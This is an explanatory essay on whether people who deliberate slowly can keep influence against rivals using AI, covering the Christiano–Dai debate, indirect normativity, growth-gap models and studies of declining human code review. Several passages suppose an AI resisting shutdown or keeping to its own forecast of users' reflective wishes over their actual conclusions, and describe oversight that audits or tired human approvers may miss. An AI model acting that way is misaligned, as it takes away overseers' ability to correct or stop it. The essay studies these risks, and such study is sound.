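Taylor considered this a major problem. In her game, two players who choose action 7 do the same thing, but in the world, the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. A mining company can't just copy its rival's order to dig at a certain spot, because the rival is already digging there. It has to copy something more general, such as a method for finding the richest ore on whatever land a company owns.

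Taylor therefore proposed treating an action as a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The theorem then holds, but someone watching the mine sees only the digging and has to infer the method. Taylor did not know how to do this in general and left it for further thought.

### Who has to hold the majority?

Christiano argued by symmetry that each of a hundred equally capable parties can expect a hundredth of the future. That is reasonable if they all act separately. But Taylor's first theorem shows that a party can lose its hundredth if enough of the others combine, even when it has an equally good AI and makes no mistakes.

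People who want time to deliberate can therefore take reassurance from her theorems only if those who protect that time hold most of the resources. The protectors must also agree to pool their efforts and to share what they win without abandoning one another, though they can disagree about what a good future is. In the five-player game, for example, two members of the losing trio could copy the rival pair by picking one colour each. The two pairs would then split the prize, and the fifth player would get nothing.

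Suppose seven groups each hold 10% of the world's resources and agree to keep the question of values open, while a rival with the remaining 30% has already written its constitution. Together the seven can secure two thirds of the future. If one or two of them join the rival, the rest can secure half. If three join, the four groups still deliberating hold 40% of the resources but have no guarantee of keeping any of it.

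## Can an AI that answers to human judgement plan as well as one with a fixed goal?

Taylor's theorems assume that a coalition can carry out its rival's strategy as skilfully as the rival does. Wei Dai doubts that people can do this through an AI that answers to them. In the comments on Christiano's essay, he described "a fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success. An AI that defers to its users even when they are wrong may plan no further ahead than they do, while a rival's AI with a fixed goal can plan as far ahead as its abilities allow.

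### Knowing that you are losing

Users can fail to see what is valuable. Dai meant not only money and land but also strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. If an AI relies on its users to choose which of these to pursue, it plans for the long term only as well as they do.

Christiano answered that users can learn from what their rivals are doing. If users expect the resources their rivals are gathering to be more useful, their AI would serve them better by gathering the same resources.

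Dai replied with an example from chess. If you play a superhuman AI, you may see that it keeps getting the better position but not know which moves would improve yours. All you can do is hand every move to your own AI and let it play directly to win, regardless of your ideas about how to win.

Handing most of the decisions to an AI may not be enough to keep up with a rival. Suppose a chess player hates losing her queen, so her AI never sacrifices it. The opposing AI will sacrifice its queen whenever that wins the game. She will therefore lose some games that an equally strong AI could have won if it were free to do the same.

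Dai's worry about strategies too cryptic for people to understand also remains. As Christiano answered, an aligned AI may not need to see the rival's plan, but this is only a partial solution. If the player's AI acts only on plans she can follow, it may find an equally good plan and be unable to use it because she can't understand it.

### What the AI should serve

Christiano wants people to give their AI instructions about near-term matters such as control and resources, but not about methods. He would avoid an order like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable", because it replaces the AI's business judgement with the user's. A better order would be to make money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits.

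Dai thought Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two ways. Christiano's earlier writings had described AI that learns much smaller preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug without causing others. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on these small preferences when arguing that AI would be safe, but on larger ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that AI that learned such small preferences was only a step in training. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources help would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about the subject. He agreed that an AI trained only on small preferences would probably not keep up.

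His reply also depends on the difference between what a person says she wants and her preferences-on-reflection, his term for what she would want after good deliberation. If an AI runs a company faster than its owner can follow, she may not be able to tell whether she is still in control. She wants to be in control, not just to feel that she is, so the AI has to go by what she would conclude if she understood the situation.

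Suppose a chess player says she wants to keep her queen, but would trade it for the win if she could see the next ten moves. An AI that serves the preferences she would have on reflection could give up the queen. If the AI estimates those preferences well enough, her inability to see ahead no longer limits its planning.

### Six meanings of "short" and "long"

Issa Rice, another participant in the discussion, found the exchange confusing and listed six ways a preference could be short or long. Christiano then said which ones he meant.

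| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The preference is about the near future. | It is about the distant future. | Short |
| What the AI optimises | The value of its next action | An open-ended goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person says now | What she would say after much thought | Long |
| Search | The AI looks at few possibilities. | It finds consequences that others miss. | A separate matter: how good the AI is at optimising |
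| How the AI reads the preference | "Whatever she wants", as a description | The particular things she wants | A separate matter |
| Human grasp of the plan | She can understand the reasons for it. | She can only evaluate it, with AI help. | He does not use these terms |

Christiano's AI would therefore think hard about what people would want on reflection, but only for fairly near-term outcomes. Abram Demski, who also works on alignment, worried that such an AI would give people sweets and junk food, because on reflection people do like the taste and avoid these foods only because of their later effects. Christiano replied that people rank near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences, so the AI would have to take those into account.

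### Plans that people can only evaluate

Rice's last distinction, between understanding a plan and evaluating it, matters most for competition. He credited it to Dai. People understand a plan if they grasp the AI's reasons for it themselves, perhaps after other AIs have explained it. They evaluate a plan if they take part in a procedure that scores it, even if nobody grasps the whole rationale.

If giving up her queen leads to checkmate in three moves, a chess player can follow the reasoning herself. If the benefit comes forty moves later, she could ask one AI to attack the plan and another to defend it, then examine the one position they disagree about. She might have good evidence for the plan without understanding it.

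Dai concluded that Christiano must be relying on evaluation, because an AI that acts only on plans people understand cannot match a superhuman strategy. In an earlier essay, Christiano had described an operator who, with help from other AIs, can judge proposals "as if she were as smart as those agents". But he considers it only a hypothesis that people with AI help can work out their preferences-on-reflection. Their judgement depends on how good the AI helpers are, and an AI could manipulate the people it consults.

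Under the proposal as Dai came to understand it, the AI takes an action if it could produce an explanation that a hypothetical human, perhaps aided by other AIs, would judge to be good. The human's way of judging would itself come from hypothetical deliberation, and the AI would work out how that deliberation should go from a real person's preferences. On this reading, the AI could carry out a plan that no real person had looked at.

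### Who decides what people would conclude?

Dai asked who the hypothetical human was supposed to be. It could be the user, an overseer judging on the user's behalf, or a metaphor for some process that is not recognisably human.

Christiano admitted that any particular process of reflection could fail. For example, he might become selfish after long reflection and reject what he now values. He still thinks an idealised process is the best available way to capture what people want, because anyone who finds a better method can make it part of the process. This defends idealised reflection in general, but developers still have to choose a particular process to start with, and that choice may affect the result.

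Even a good process will sometimes contradict the user. Rice pointed out that reflection is supposed to change people's minds, so an AI that follows the user's reflective views is likely to make the present user unhappy. Christiano answered that her "actual preferences" are what matter, and that she would prefer an AI that satisfies them to any other. That is almost true by definition, but it helps her little if the AI has estimated those preferences wrongly.

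The conflict is sharpest when a person tries to switch the AI off. Dai contrasted Christiano's proposal with an older definition of corrigibility, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. It has four requirements:

- The AI must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not manipulate or deceive them.
- It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken.
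- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

Under this definition, an AI has to let a person press the button even if it thinks she is making a mistake. Dai pointed out that an AI serving the preferences she would have on reflection might conclude that she would want it to keep running, and then resist.

Christiano replied that an AI serving these preferences will be corrigible only if people would, on reflection, want it to be. He expects that they often would, but suggested that developers might require corrigibility in all cases, as a safeguard against the AI's errors.

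This safeguard brings back some of the handicap. If the chess player can stop her AI, she can also stop it from making a winning sacrifice. Her AI can plan freely for most of the game if she intervenes only when something seems badly wrong, but it will play little better than she does if she objects to every surprising move. Human review also takes time, which can slow growth even when the reviewers are right.

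### Acting now on a forecast of later deliberation

People can take years to work out what they want on reflection, while an AI in a competition may have to act within hours. Under indirect normativity, the AI's goal is whatever people would conclude after deliberating, so it can act on a forecast of their conclusion before they reach it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu sketched one version in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report that is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In its leading example, a camera still shows a diamond on its pedestal, but the AI guarding the diamond may know that somebody has tampered with the camera. The report suggests that if developers could get honest answers to plain questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people could use such answers to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI, without having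 to ask it directly which future is best.

In their scheme, the user compares possible versions of herself a short time from now. In one future the AI locks the door tonight, and in another it does not. She asks simple questions about each, such as whether she has eaten and whether anyone has attacked her. Then she picks the version she would most trust to make the next decision. That person picks the next, and so on. She can also choose someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser. If $H_t$ is the person at step $t$, the rule is:

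$$H_{t+1} = \text{the person to whom } H_t \text{ most wants to delegate}$$

After many steps the chain reaches a final delegate, $H_{\text{limit}}$. The AI predicts how much this person would like the result of each action $a$, written $U_{H_{\text{limit}}}(a)$, and chooses the best:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \, U_{H_{\text{limit}}}(a)$$

Each person in the chain has to judge little more than the next step, but the last person may be wise enough to judge the distant future. The AI predicts all of their choices, so it can act today on the result of deliberation that would take people generations.

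Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to predict distant people's conclusions in any detail. An AI deciding whether to buy a stretch of desert, for example, doesn't need to know whether people will eventually want the land for solar panels, a nature reserve or a temple. It only has to predict that they will be glad to be alive and to have the choice. An unaligned AI also has to work out which resources its future copies will find useful, so both AIs need much the same reasoning about power. The aligned AI must also learn what its users mean by being safe and how they want to grow and change.

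An AI following indirect normativity in this way would mostly try to keep people safe, gain flexible influence and wait. Christiano warned that an AI would be much worse if it first estimated people's values and then acted on that estimate. He thought developers could build such an AI by accident, through a series of steps that each seemed harmless. He suggested that a more natural way for an AI to serve its users is to get into a good position and ask them later.

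The proposal assumes that the people involved reason sensibly and that the AI understands them at a basic level. It also assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy while the AI pursues complex plans for influence, and that people will accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to decide. Christiano and colleagues note that these last two conditions are basically the strategy-stealing assumption. Their scheme therefore explains how an AI could serve undecided people if that assumption holds, but it gives no independent reason to believe it.

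### Small errors in a long chain

A long chain of delegation can go wrong a little at a time. Suppose each handover has a probability $e$ of sending the process permanently off course, independently of the others. After $n$ handovers, the probability that it is still on course is:

$$(1-e)^n$$

With one handover a day for ten years, $n$ is 3,650. If $e$ is one in ten thousand, the process has about a 69% chance of staying on course. If $e$ is one in a thousand, the chance is less than 3%.

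Christiano and colleagues consider this risk essentially inevitable. People already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, so they depend on the same kind of chain even without AI. The calculation also overstates the risk if people can notice an error and reverse it. But some errors may be too gradual to notice. Christiano and colleagues imagine people breathing slightly unsuitable air that damages their judgement so slowly that daily checks would find nothing wrong.

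Other parts of the scheme are also unfinished. The AI would have to answer questions about futures that never happen, such as what its user would say next week if it took a different action today. The paper leaves open whether developers can get reliable answers to these questions. It also calls for people in one possible future to judge another, because the AI could otherwise get a high score by making people easy to please.

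If people deliberate for thirty years and reach a conclusion the AI did not predict, they are still in control only if the AI follows that conclusion. If it keeps to its forecast because it considers the forecast a better account of their reflective views, its model of them has replaced their own judgement. An AI that buys the desert and waits leaves people free to overrule it. If it has already used the land for a purpose it predicted they would choose, they may no longer be able to choose a different one.

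### Decisions that cannot wait

An AI cannot postpone every question of value. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), mentions early decisions about settling space and governing the world after AI overtakes people, where wrong answers could become permanent. In some cases the AI will not be able to ask people, perhaps because the question is too complicated for them to understand or because there is no time. The answer may also depend on how the AI words the question. If it can predict that one wording will get a yes and another a no, people's answer no longer settles the matter.

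Carlsmith thinks AI will then have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is a large part of what philosophers do. In ethics, there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People may still care whether an AI reasons in a way they would endorse on reflection, even if they cannot describe that way of reasoning. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of such reasoning, but thinks getting it to reason that way in practice is the harder problem.

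Dai doubts that developers can check whether they have made an AI good at philosophy. A chess player eventually finds out whether a sacrifice won the game, but philosophers get no such result. In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai argued that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that human judgement is unsafe to rely on when a superhuman AI is optimising for human approval. An AI might also seem good at philosophy while missing important parts of it. Because people disagree so much, a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

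He has long wanted researchers to study metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that he was not making much progress alone and asked why almost nobody else was interested.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at Forethought, is more hopeful and puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so AI could make progress quickly once it was good enough. Humans acquired some philosophical knowledge even though they evolved to reproduce, so an AI trained for philosophy might do better.

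Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their philosophical reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best of these AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people and AIs being able to recognise when philosophy is better than their own. The process might also produce an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who are equally skilled and never agree. On the Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

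The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs with different rules for reasoning, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. Developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those AIs about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an AI might reason very well and still reach the wrong moral view if it starts from the wrong intuitions. If Carlsmith is right that ethics depends partly on how humans in particular reason, success in physics may be an especially poor guide to how well an AI reasons about ethics.

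Experiments could make this dispute less speculative. Carlsmith proposes letting AIs reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps even modify themselves, in a safely contained setting, so that researchers can see what views they reach. He also suggests training them on real-life examples of people applying a principle to a new case, which he thinks would be more useful training material than most academic papers. These experiments could show whether an AI reflects in ways people recognise and endorse, but not whether its conclusions are right.

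### Where the disagreement lies now

Dai's chess example shows that people cannot compete if they insist on choosing or understanding every move. Christiano accepts this, but the AI he proposes would not need them to do either. So if an AI can estimate its users' reflective preferences accurately, Dai's argument does not show that it must plan worse than one with a fixed goal. A rough estimate may be enough for the many decisions that only require keeping people safe and their options open.

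Christiano and Dai came closest to agreeing on what could go wrong. Christiano had argued that corrigibility is relatively easy for an AI to learn. Dai replied that the AI must also learn how its users would want to reflect, and whose reflection counts. Otherwise it might understand that users want to be able to correct it today, but wrongly conclude that they would give up this power after more thought. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and called failure to achieve this "the main way that you are going to fail".

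Decisions that cannot wait are harder, because a rough estimate may not be enough for them and nobody yet has a trusted way to check a better one. Carlsmith would start with AIs that can behave safely without sophisticated philosophy, since lying about one's motives or killing people is plainly wrong, and then use them to help with the harder cases. Dai fears that AIs could surpass people in most fields while their philosophy lags behind, and that by then it would be too late to pause. He later noticed one narrow way out, if the AIs realise they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters. He expects they will probably lack this ability too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical skill.

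## How much influence does slower deliberation lose?

An AI that plans as well as its rival can still fall behind if it has to wait for people. How far it falls behind depends mostly on whether the waiting sets its users back once or slows their growth every year.

### One-time losses and growth gaps

Suppose people who want time to deliberate hold 99% of the world's resources and a rival holds 1%, as in Christiano's example. If deliberating makes the people lose a tenth of their resources once, they have 89.1% of the original total and the rival has 1%, so they still hold 98.9% of what remains.

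A growth gap, the difference between the rival's yearly growth rate and theirs, does more damage because it compounds. Let $O(t)$ be the odds after $t$ years, meaning the deliberating side's resources divided by the rival's:

$$O(t) = O(0)\, e^{-\text{gap}\,\cdot\, t}$$

This model is only an illustration. It assumes that the gap in growth rates never changes and that the two sides neither fight nor trade. Suppose the people start with 99 times as much as the rival. If the rival grows 5 percentage points a year faster (say 8% against 3%), the two sides own equal amounts after about 92 years. With a gap of 50 points, this takes about 9 years.

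The decline is so small at first that anyone judging by the first two decades would think slower deliberation loses almost no influence. With a gap of 5 points, the people still hold 97% after 20 years and 89% after 50, but only 50% after 92.

### The gap people can afford

Rearranging the formula gives the largest gap that people can tolerate if they want to deliberate for $T$ years and end with odds of at least $O_{\min}$:

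$$\text{gap}_{\max} = \frac{\ln\left(O(0)/O_{\min}\right)}{T}$$

To keep 90% of the resources, people need final odds of at least 9. If they start with odds of 99, they can deliberate for a century as long as the gap stays below $\ln(11)/100$, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. The table lists the maximum gap for other cases, in the same units.

| Share still held at the end | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
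|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 46 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

An actor that starts with a smaller share of resources can tolerate only a smaller gap in growth rates. In the example of two actors with the same AI, each starts with half the resources. If the deliberating actor takes fifty years and wants to end with nine tenths of the influence it would otherwise have had, its annual growth rate can be only 0.4 percentage points below its rival's. A gap of 15 points would leave it with about a thousandth of that influence.

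Deliberation might instead cut growth by a fixed proportion. If people always grow at 90% of the rival's rate, the gap is 0.3 points when the rival grows at 3% a year and 10 points when it grows at 100%. What matters then is how much the rival grows in total before the contest ends, perhaps because nothing is left to claim. If the rival grows by a factor $F$ and the people's growth rate is lower by a proportion $s$, the final odds are:

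$$O_{\text{end}} = O(0)\, F^{-s}$$

When $s$ is one tenth, people who start with 99% end with 96% if the rival grows a millionfold and 86% if it grows a trillionfold. They lose the same amount whether this growth takes a decade or a millennium.

### Saving and spending

People also want to spend resources on things other than the long-term future, such as food, holidays and their children's schooling. In one of Christiano's examples, humans hold 99% of the world's resources but devote only a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an unaligned AI holding 1% devotes everything to it. The humans then have 9.9 units in the contest against the AI's 1, so the AI can expect about 9% of the influence. (Christiano rounds this to 10%.)

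He calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. The tenth that people set aside can grow as fast as the AI's resources, so the odds stay at 9.9 to 1. He adds that the majority might recover what it lost, for example by taxing savers. That would work here only if people could still tax the AI.

How people save determines whether the advantage occurs only once. Suppose capital earns 5% a year. If people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and reinvest all its earnings, the fund keeps pace with the AI. But if they keep all their wealth together and reinvest only a tenth of each year's income, their wealth grows at 0.5% a year while the AI's grows at 5%, and the AI catches up in about a century. People who want to deliberate for a long time therefore need the fund.

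Wei Dai thought Christiano's answer was "too glib" because people might, on reflection, wish they had cared much more about the long term. If so, they could lose much of the universe's potential value even if the AI gained an advantage only once, and he was not sure it would happen only once.

In Christiano's example the loss is moderate, since the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to 9%. The loss becomes severe if people set aside less for the future. The AI gets half the influence if they set aside a hundredth of their resources, and 91% if they set aside a thousandth. Dai also pointed out that people's values may be inconsistent over time. Someone might spend nine tenths of her wealth this year, intending to save the rest, and next year want to spend nine tenths of what remains. She would then have a hundredth of her wealth left instead of the tenth she meant to save.

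Christiano expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with gathering and defending resources, though he says he isn't confident of this. His argument also allows that people may lose little influence by deliberating, because a person can enjoy a holiday without slowing down the AI that manages her savings.

### Which decisions hold up growth?

Deciding on final goals can usually wait, because a factory keeps running while its owners argue about what the profits are for. Approving the AI's daily actions is different, because each action has to wait for the last approval. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law describes the effect. If people take up a share $h$ of the time a job originally took, and AI does the rest $k$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

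$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

Suppose AI speeds up its part of a job a hundredfold. A rival that involves no people works 100 times as fast as before. If people still need a tenth of the original time for their part, the job goes only about 9 times as fast. If they need a thousandth, it goes about 91 times as fast. People can therefore stay involved without slowing the job much if they make a few large decisions, but not if they check every step.

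Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment that came close to this division of labour. People chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, while a team of the company's AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a problem with a clear score is unusually easy to hand over.

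Some questions about what people want also hold up growth, such as whether a town will accept a mine beside it. An AI that waits for the town's answer loses time, and one that guesses may destroy something people would have wanted to keep.

### What human review has cost so far

The best measurements come from programming, because AI now writes much of the code at some companies and people used to check most of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set the goal of doubling each engineer's output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

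The company reached its target after ten months. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. If the reviewers had kept their old workload and the company had kept its old standard of review, it could have handled only about half of what its developers produced.

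The company let the standard fall instead. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. This is only a correlation, since AI-written changes may differ in other ways. The true delay may also be longer, because the company had begun to let some changes skip human review.

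Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI use and by 54% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted open-source changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

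These studies mostly show people giving up review, so they provide little evidence of what people would have lost by keeping it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring that loss. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, used to ask users to approve individual actions. Among its business customers, those who let an automatic check do this instead produced about 25% more pull requests. They chose the setting themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway. If the setting accounts for the whole difference, approving actions by hand reduced the number of pull requests by about a fifth.

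In the model, a majority that lost a fifth of its resources once would still hold 98.8% of the total. If approvals instead cut its growth rate by a fifth, the result would depend on how fast the rival grows. When the rival grows 10% a year, the majority grows 2 percentage points slower, a gap just small enough for it to keep 90% of the total for a century. At 50% a year, the gap is 10 points and the rival catches up in 46 years.

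The approvals also seem to have added little safety. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, during each session, replaced one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. As testers tired, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the tool, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But people also approved 97% of requests for individual actions in ordinary use. They rejected 39% of the AI's plans, which suggests that they exercise more judgement when asked about a whole plan.

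### Do these costs carry over?

None of the studies measured anyone's share of influence. The number of pull requests is a poor measure even of useful software, and *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Programming is also unusually easy to speed up. Building a power station takes months of pouring concrete, so a day of human review would add a much smaller proportion to its schedule than to a software project's.

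Reviewers in these studies were mostly looking for bugs. People trying to stay in control would also have to check whether the AI was gathering power for itself or closing off options they might want later, which could take longer. But careful review can also prevent mistakes that would do more harm than the delay. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo a larger share of changes as human review declined, but that share is a poor measure of slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

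Slower deliberation does not necessarily slow growth. If human approval always reduces output by a fifth, and this does not reduce what people reinvest, output drops once but keeps growing at the same rate. The danger comes when AI keeps getting faster and people do not. In the extreme case where people must approve everything, the deliberating side can grow only as fast as its supply of reviewers, so the gap in growth rates is nearly as large as the rival's entire growth rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in 2026 that human review had already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

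People can avoid this if the work of oversight grows more slowly than the work they oversee. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a sample of an AI company's projects and question the people responsible for them, without AI help, to see whether they understand what they approved. If a proportion $f$ of projects would fail, the probability that $n$ random audits catch at least one is:

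$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits will catch at least one of them with 99% probability, whether the company has a hundred projects or a million. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. The scheme would reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single project in a million that hands control to an AI. Nobody has tried it yet.

Better AI could also reduce the need for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. The same work cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. People who kept checking that often would have trouble competing with a rival whose AI runs for months.

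### A delay of decades against billions of years

By Christiano's reasoning, people who start settling space fifty years late lose only about a twenty-millionth of what they could have had, provided no rival takes their place. The absolute loss is still enormous. According to *astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the energy that goes to waste each year could have powered a civilisation like ours for many billions of years. The entry takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which measures the loss in lives. The reachable universe could support a vast number of happy people, so every year of delay means that a great many of them never live. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should nonetheless make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because it matters most that people settle space at all.

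If the resources last a billion years, a decade's delay loses about a hundred-millionth of their value. If avoiding that delay meant accepting a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything, it would lose a thousandth of the value in expectation, or 100,000 times as much. Avoiding the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it adds almost no risk. This rough calculation covers only the very long run, though. A delay of decades matters much more to people alive today, many of whom would die before it ended.

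### A race to arrive first

Waiting loses far more influence if a rival is ready to leave. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith suggested that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect more. If two groups send out equally fast probes and one starts fifty years earlier, it reaches every star first. If the first to arrive can hold what it finds, the late group loses almost all of the universe, compared with a twenty-millionth if it had no rival.

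However, people could launch probes to a galaxy as early as their rival does, before they know what they want from it. They could tell the probes to claim resources, leave them intact and wait for further instructions. They would then be trusting the probes to stay loyal for as long as a message takes to arrive, which can be millions of years for another galaxy.

Leaving first also matters less than travelling fast. A probe that starts fifty years late but flies 1% faster overtakes its rival after about 5,000 years, and most galaxies are millions of light years away. If people's AI spends those fifty years improving the engines while they deliberate, they may lose only the nearest stars. But a rival willing to use more resources to go faster would have the advantage. Carlsmith imagines one that burns up whole galaxies to reach the next a little sooner. That strategy doesn't help people who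 want to keep the galaxies until they have finished deliberating.

### Commitment races and logical time

Dai's example of bargaining with distant civilisations involves a kind of delay that is not measured in calendar time. Suppose two parties must agree on how to divide ten units, or both get nothing. If one commits irrevocably to accepting no less than eight, and the other learns of this, the other does best to take two. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning the other's demand, but if both demand eight, both get nothing. This rush to commit is known as a commitment race.

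Civilisations might face this problem even if they can never exchange a message, because each might predict how the other would bargain and act on the prediction. Who moves first then has little to do with dates. A civilisation that has worked out its counterpart's demand has to respond to it, as if it had heard the demand. Researchers call this kind of order "logical time", and the more a party works out, the later it is in that order.

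In these terms, Dai's worry is that a race against unaligned AI could use up a great deal of logical time within a few years. People could then lose out even if they kept 99% of the resources and there were no growth gap.

Finnveden thinks most computation is harmless because a party moves forward in logical time only when it learns something relevant to the bargain. An AI that studies how agents in other worlds bargain would move far forward. He thinks people can postpone these decisions for as long as they like if they avoid learning relevant things in the meantime.

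He thought bargaining with rival AIs on Earth might cause a problem by teaching an AI something about bargaining with other worlds. It was not obvious to him that this would be harmful, but if it was, people could forbid the competing AI to bargain with other worlds and commit to replacing it later with a naive AI that had learned nothing from the competition. The new AI would be as early in logical time as its makers were when they wrote it.

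This would reset what the AI knows, but people learn too. People who deliberate for a long time about what is valuable may well think about other civilisations and what they want. If they do, the deliberation itself uses up logical time, and a naive AI that takes instructions from them is no longer naive in the way Finnveden's answer requires.

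## Can people deliberate safely when rivals use AI to persuade them?

A deliberating actor can grow as fast as its rival and still lose if the rival threatens or influences the people who are deliberating. Three of the possible failures Christiano lists are of this kind: a rival can threaten people's lives, change what they want, or hold values that people happen to be easily persuaded to adopt.

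### Keeping people alive

An AI that serves people who are still deciding what they want has to keep them alive, unlike an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Christiano points out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of someone's values only while that person is alive. A rival can therefore gain leverage over the first AI by threatening people, or the ecosystems that feed them, without attacking any factories.

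Machines are vulnerable too, because they need power stations, chip factories and spare parts, which a conflict might damage more easily than farmland. In an emergency, people could go into cold storage and come back to deliberate once it was safe. Christiano thinks this would work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it. He thinks it will almost certainly be unnecessary.

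### Changing what people want

If an aligned AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival only has to persuade Paul to want the rival's constitution, and Paul's AI will help spread it. Better alignment doesn't prevent this, because a more faithful AI will also follow Paul's new wishes more faithfully.

People can protect their bodies without giving up much that they value, for example by living behind thick walls and breathing filtered air. To protect their minds in the same way, they would have to shut out other people. Paul Christiano thinks this could make persuasion a worse problem than physical threats.

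### Values that are easier to argue for

Persuasion may be asymmetric, in that some values spread more easily than others even when nobody targets a particular person. Christiano imagines that people are easier to convince of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of something subtler. Supporters of complexity can then gain influence by arguing for it, while supporters of subtler values can't do the same, even with the same AI and budget, because their arguments are less persuasive.

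If converts go on to convert others, a small advantage in persuasion compounds. A movement that grows one percentage point a year faster than a rival that starts at the same size will be about 2.7 times as large after a century.

Christiano considers this more important in the end than people's fragility, because it matters before anyone has powerful AI. Changing Paul's mind redirects an AI only once an AI manages a lot for him. But people already control almost all resources themselves, so a movement that wins arguments gains influence today. It may also gain a say in what the first powerful AI systems are for.

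Changing one's mind after an argument is often good, and Christiano has mixed feelings about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. His own views came partly from processes he wouldn't endorse, which makes him more sympathetic to future people who change their views because of sophisticated arguments. But if somebody searched by brute force through possible arguments until one convinced people to maximise complexity, he wouldn't conclude that the result was probably fine. Such a search selects for arguments that persuade people, whether or not they give good reasons.

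### A filter as capable as the attacker

Christiano's main defence would be AI that examines most messages before he sees them and tells him how each is likely to affect him. If a message would lead him to a false belief, his AI explains the error. If it contains a threat, his AI helps him follow the policy on threats he has already chosen. The AI can also lower the sender's reputation or provide evidence for a legal claim. He thinks outright filtering would be the smaller part of the defence.

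He argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker's AI writes a thousand messages, predicts how each would affect Paul, and sends the one that would mislead him most. If Paul's AI is equally good at predicting Paul, it can make the same prediction when the message arrives. It can then judge the message by its predicted effects, without having to work out whether the sender is malicious.

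Christiano also gave a more formal version. Let $X$ be the judgement that Paul would reach after good deliberation, let $X'$ be what he actually says, and let $X''$ be his AI's best estimate of $X$ after hearing him. If the AI has all the information $I$ that the attacker has, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[X'' \mid I] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I]$$

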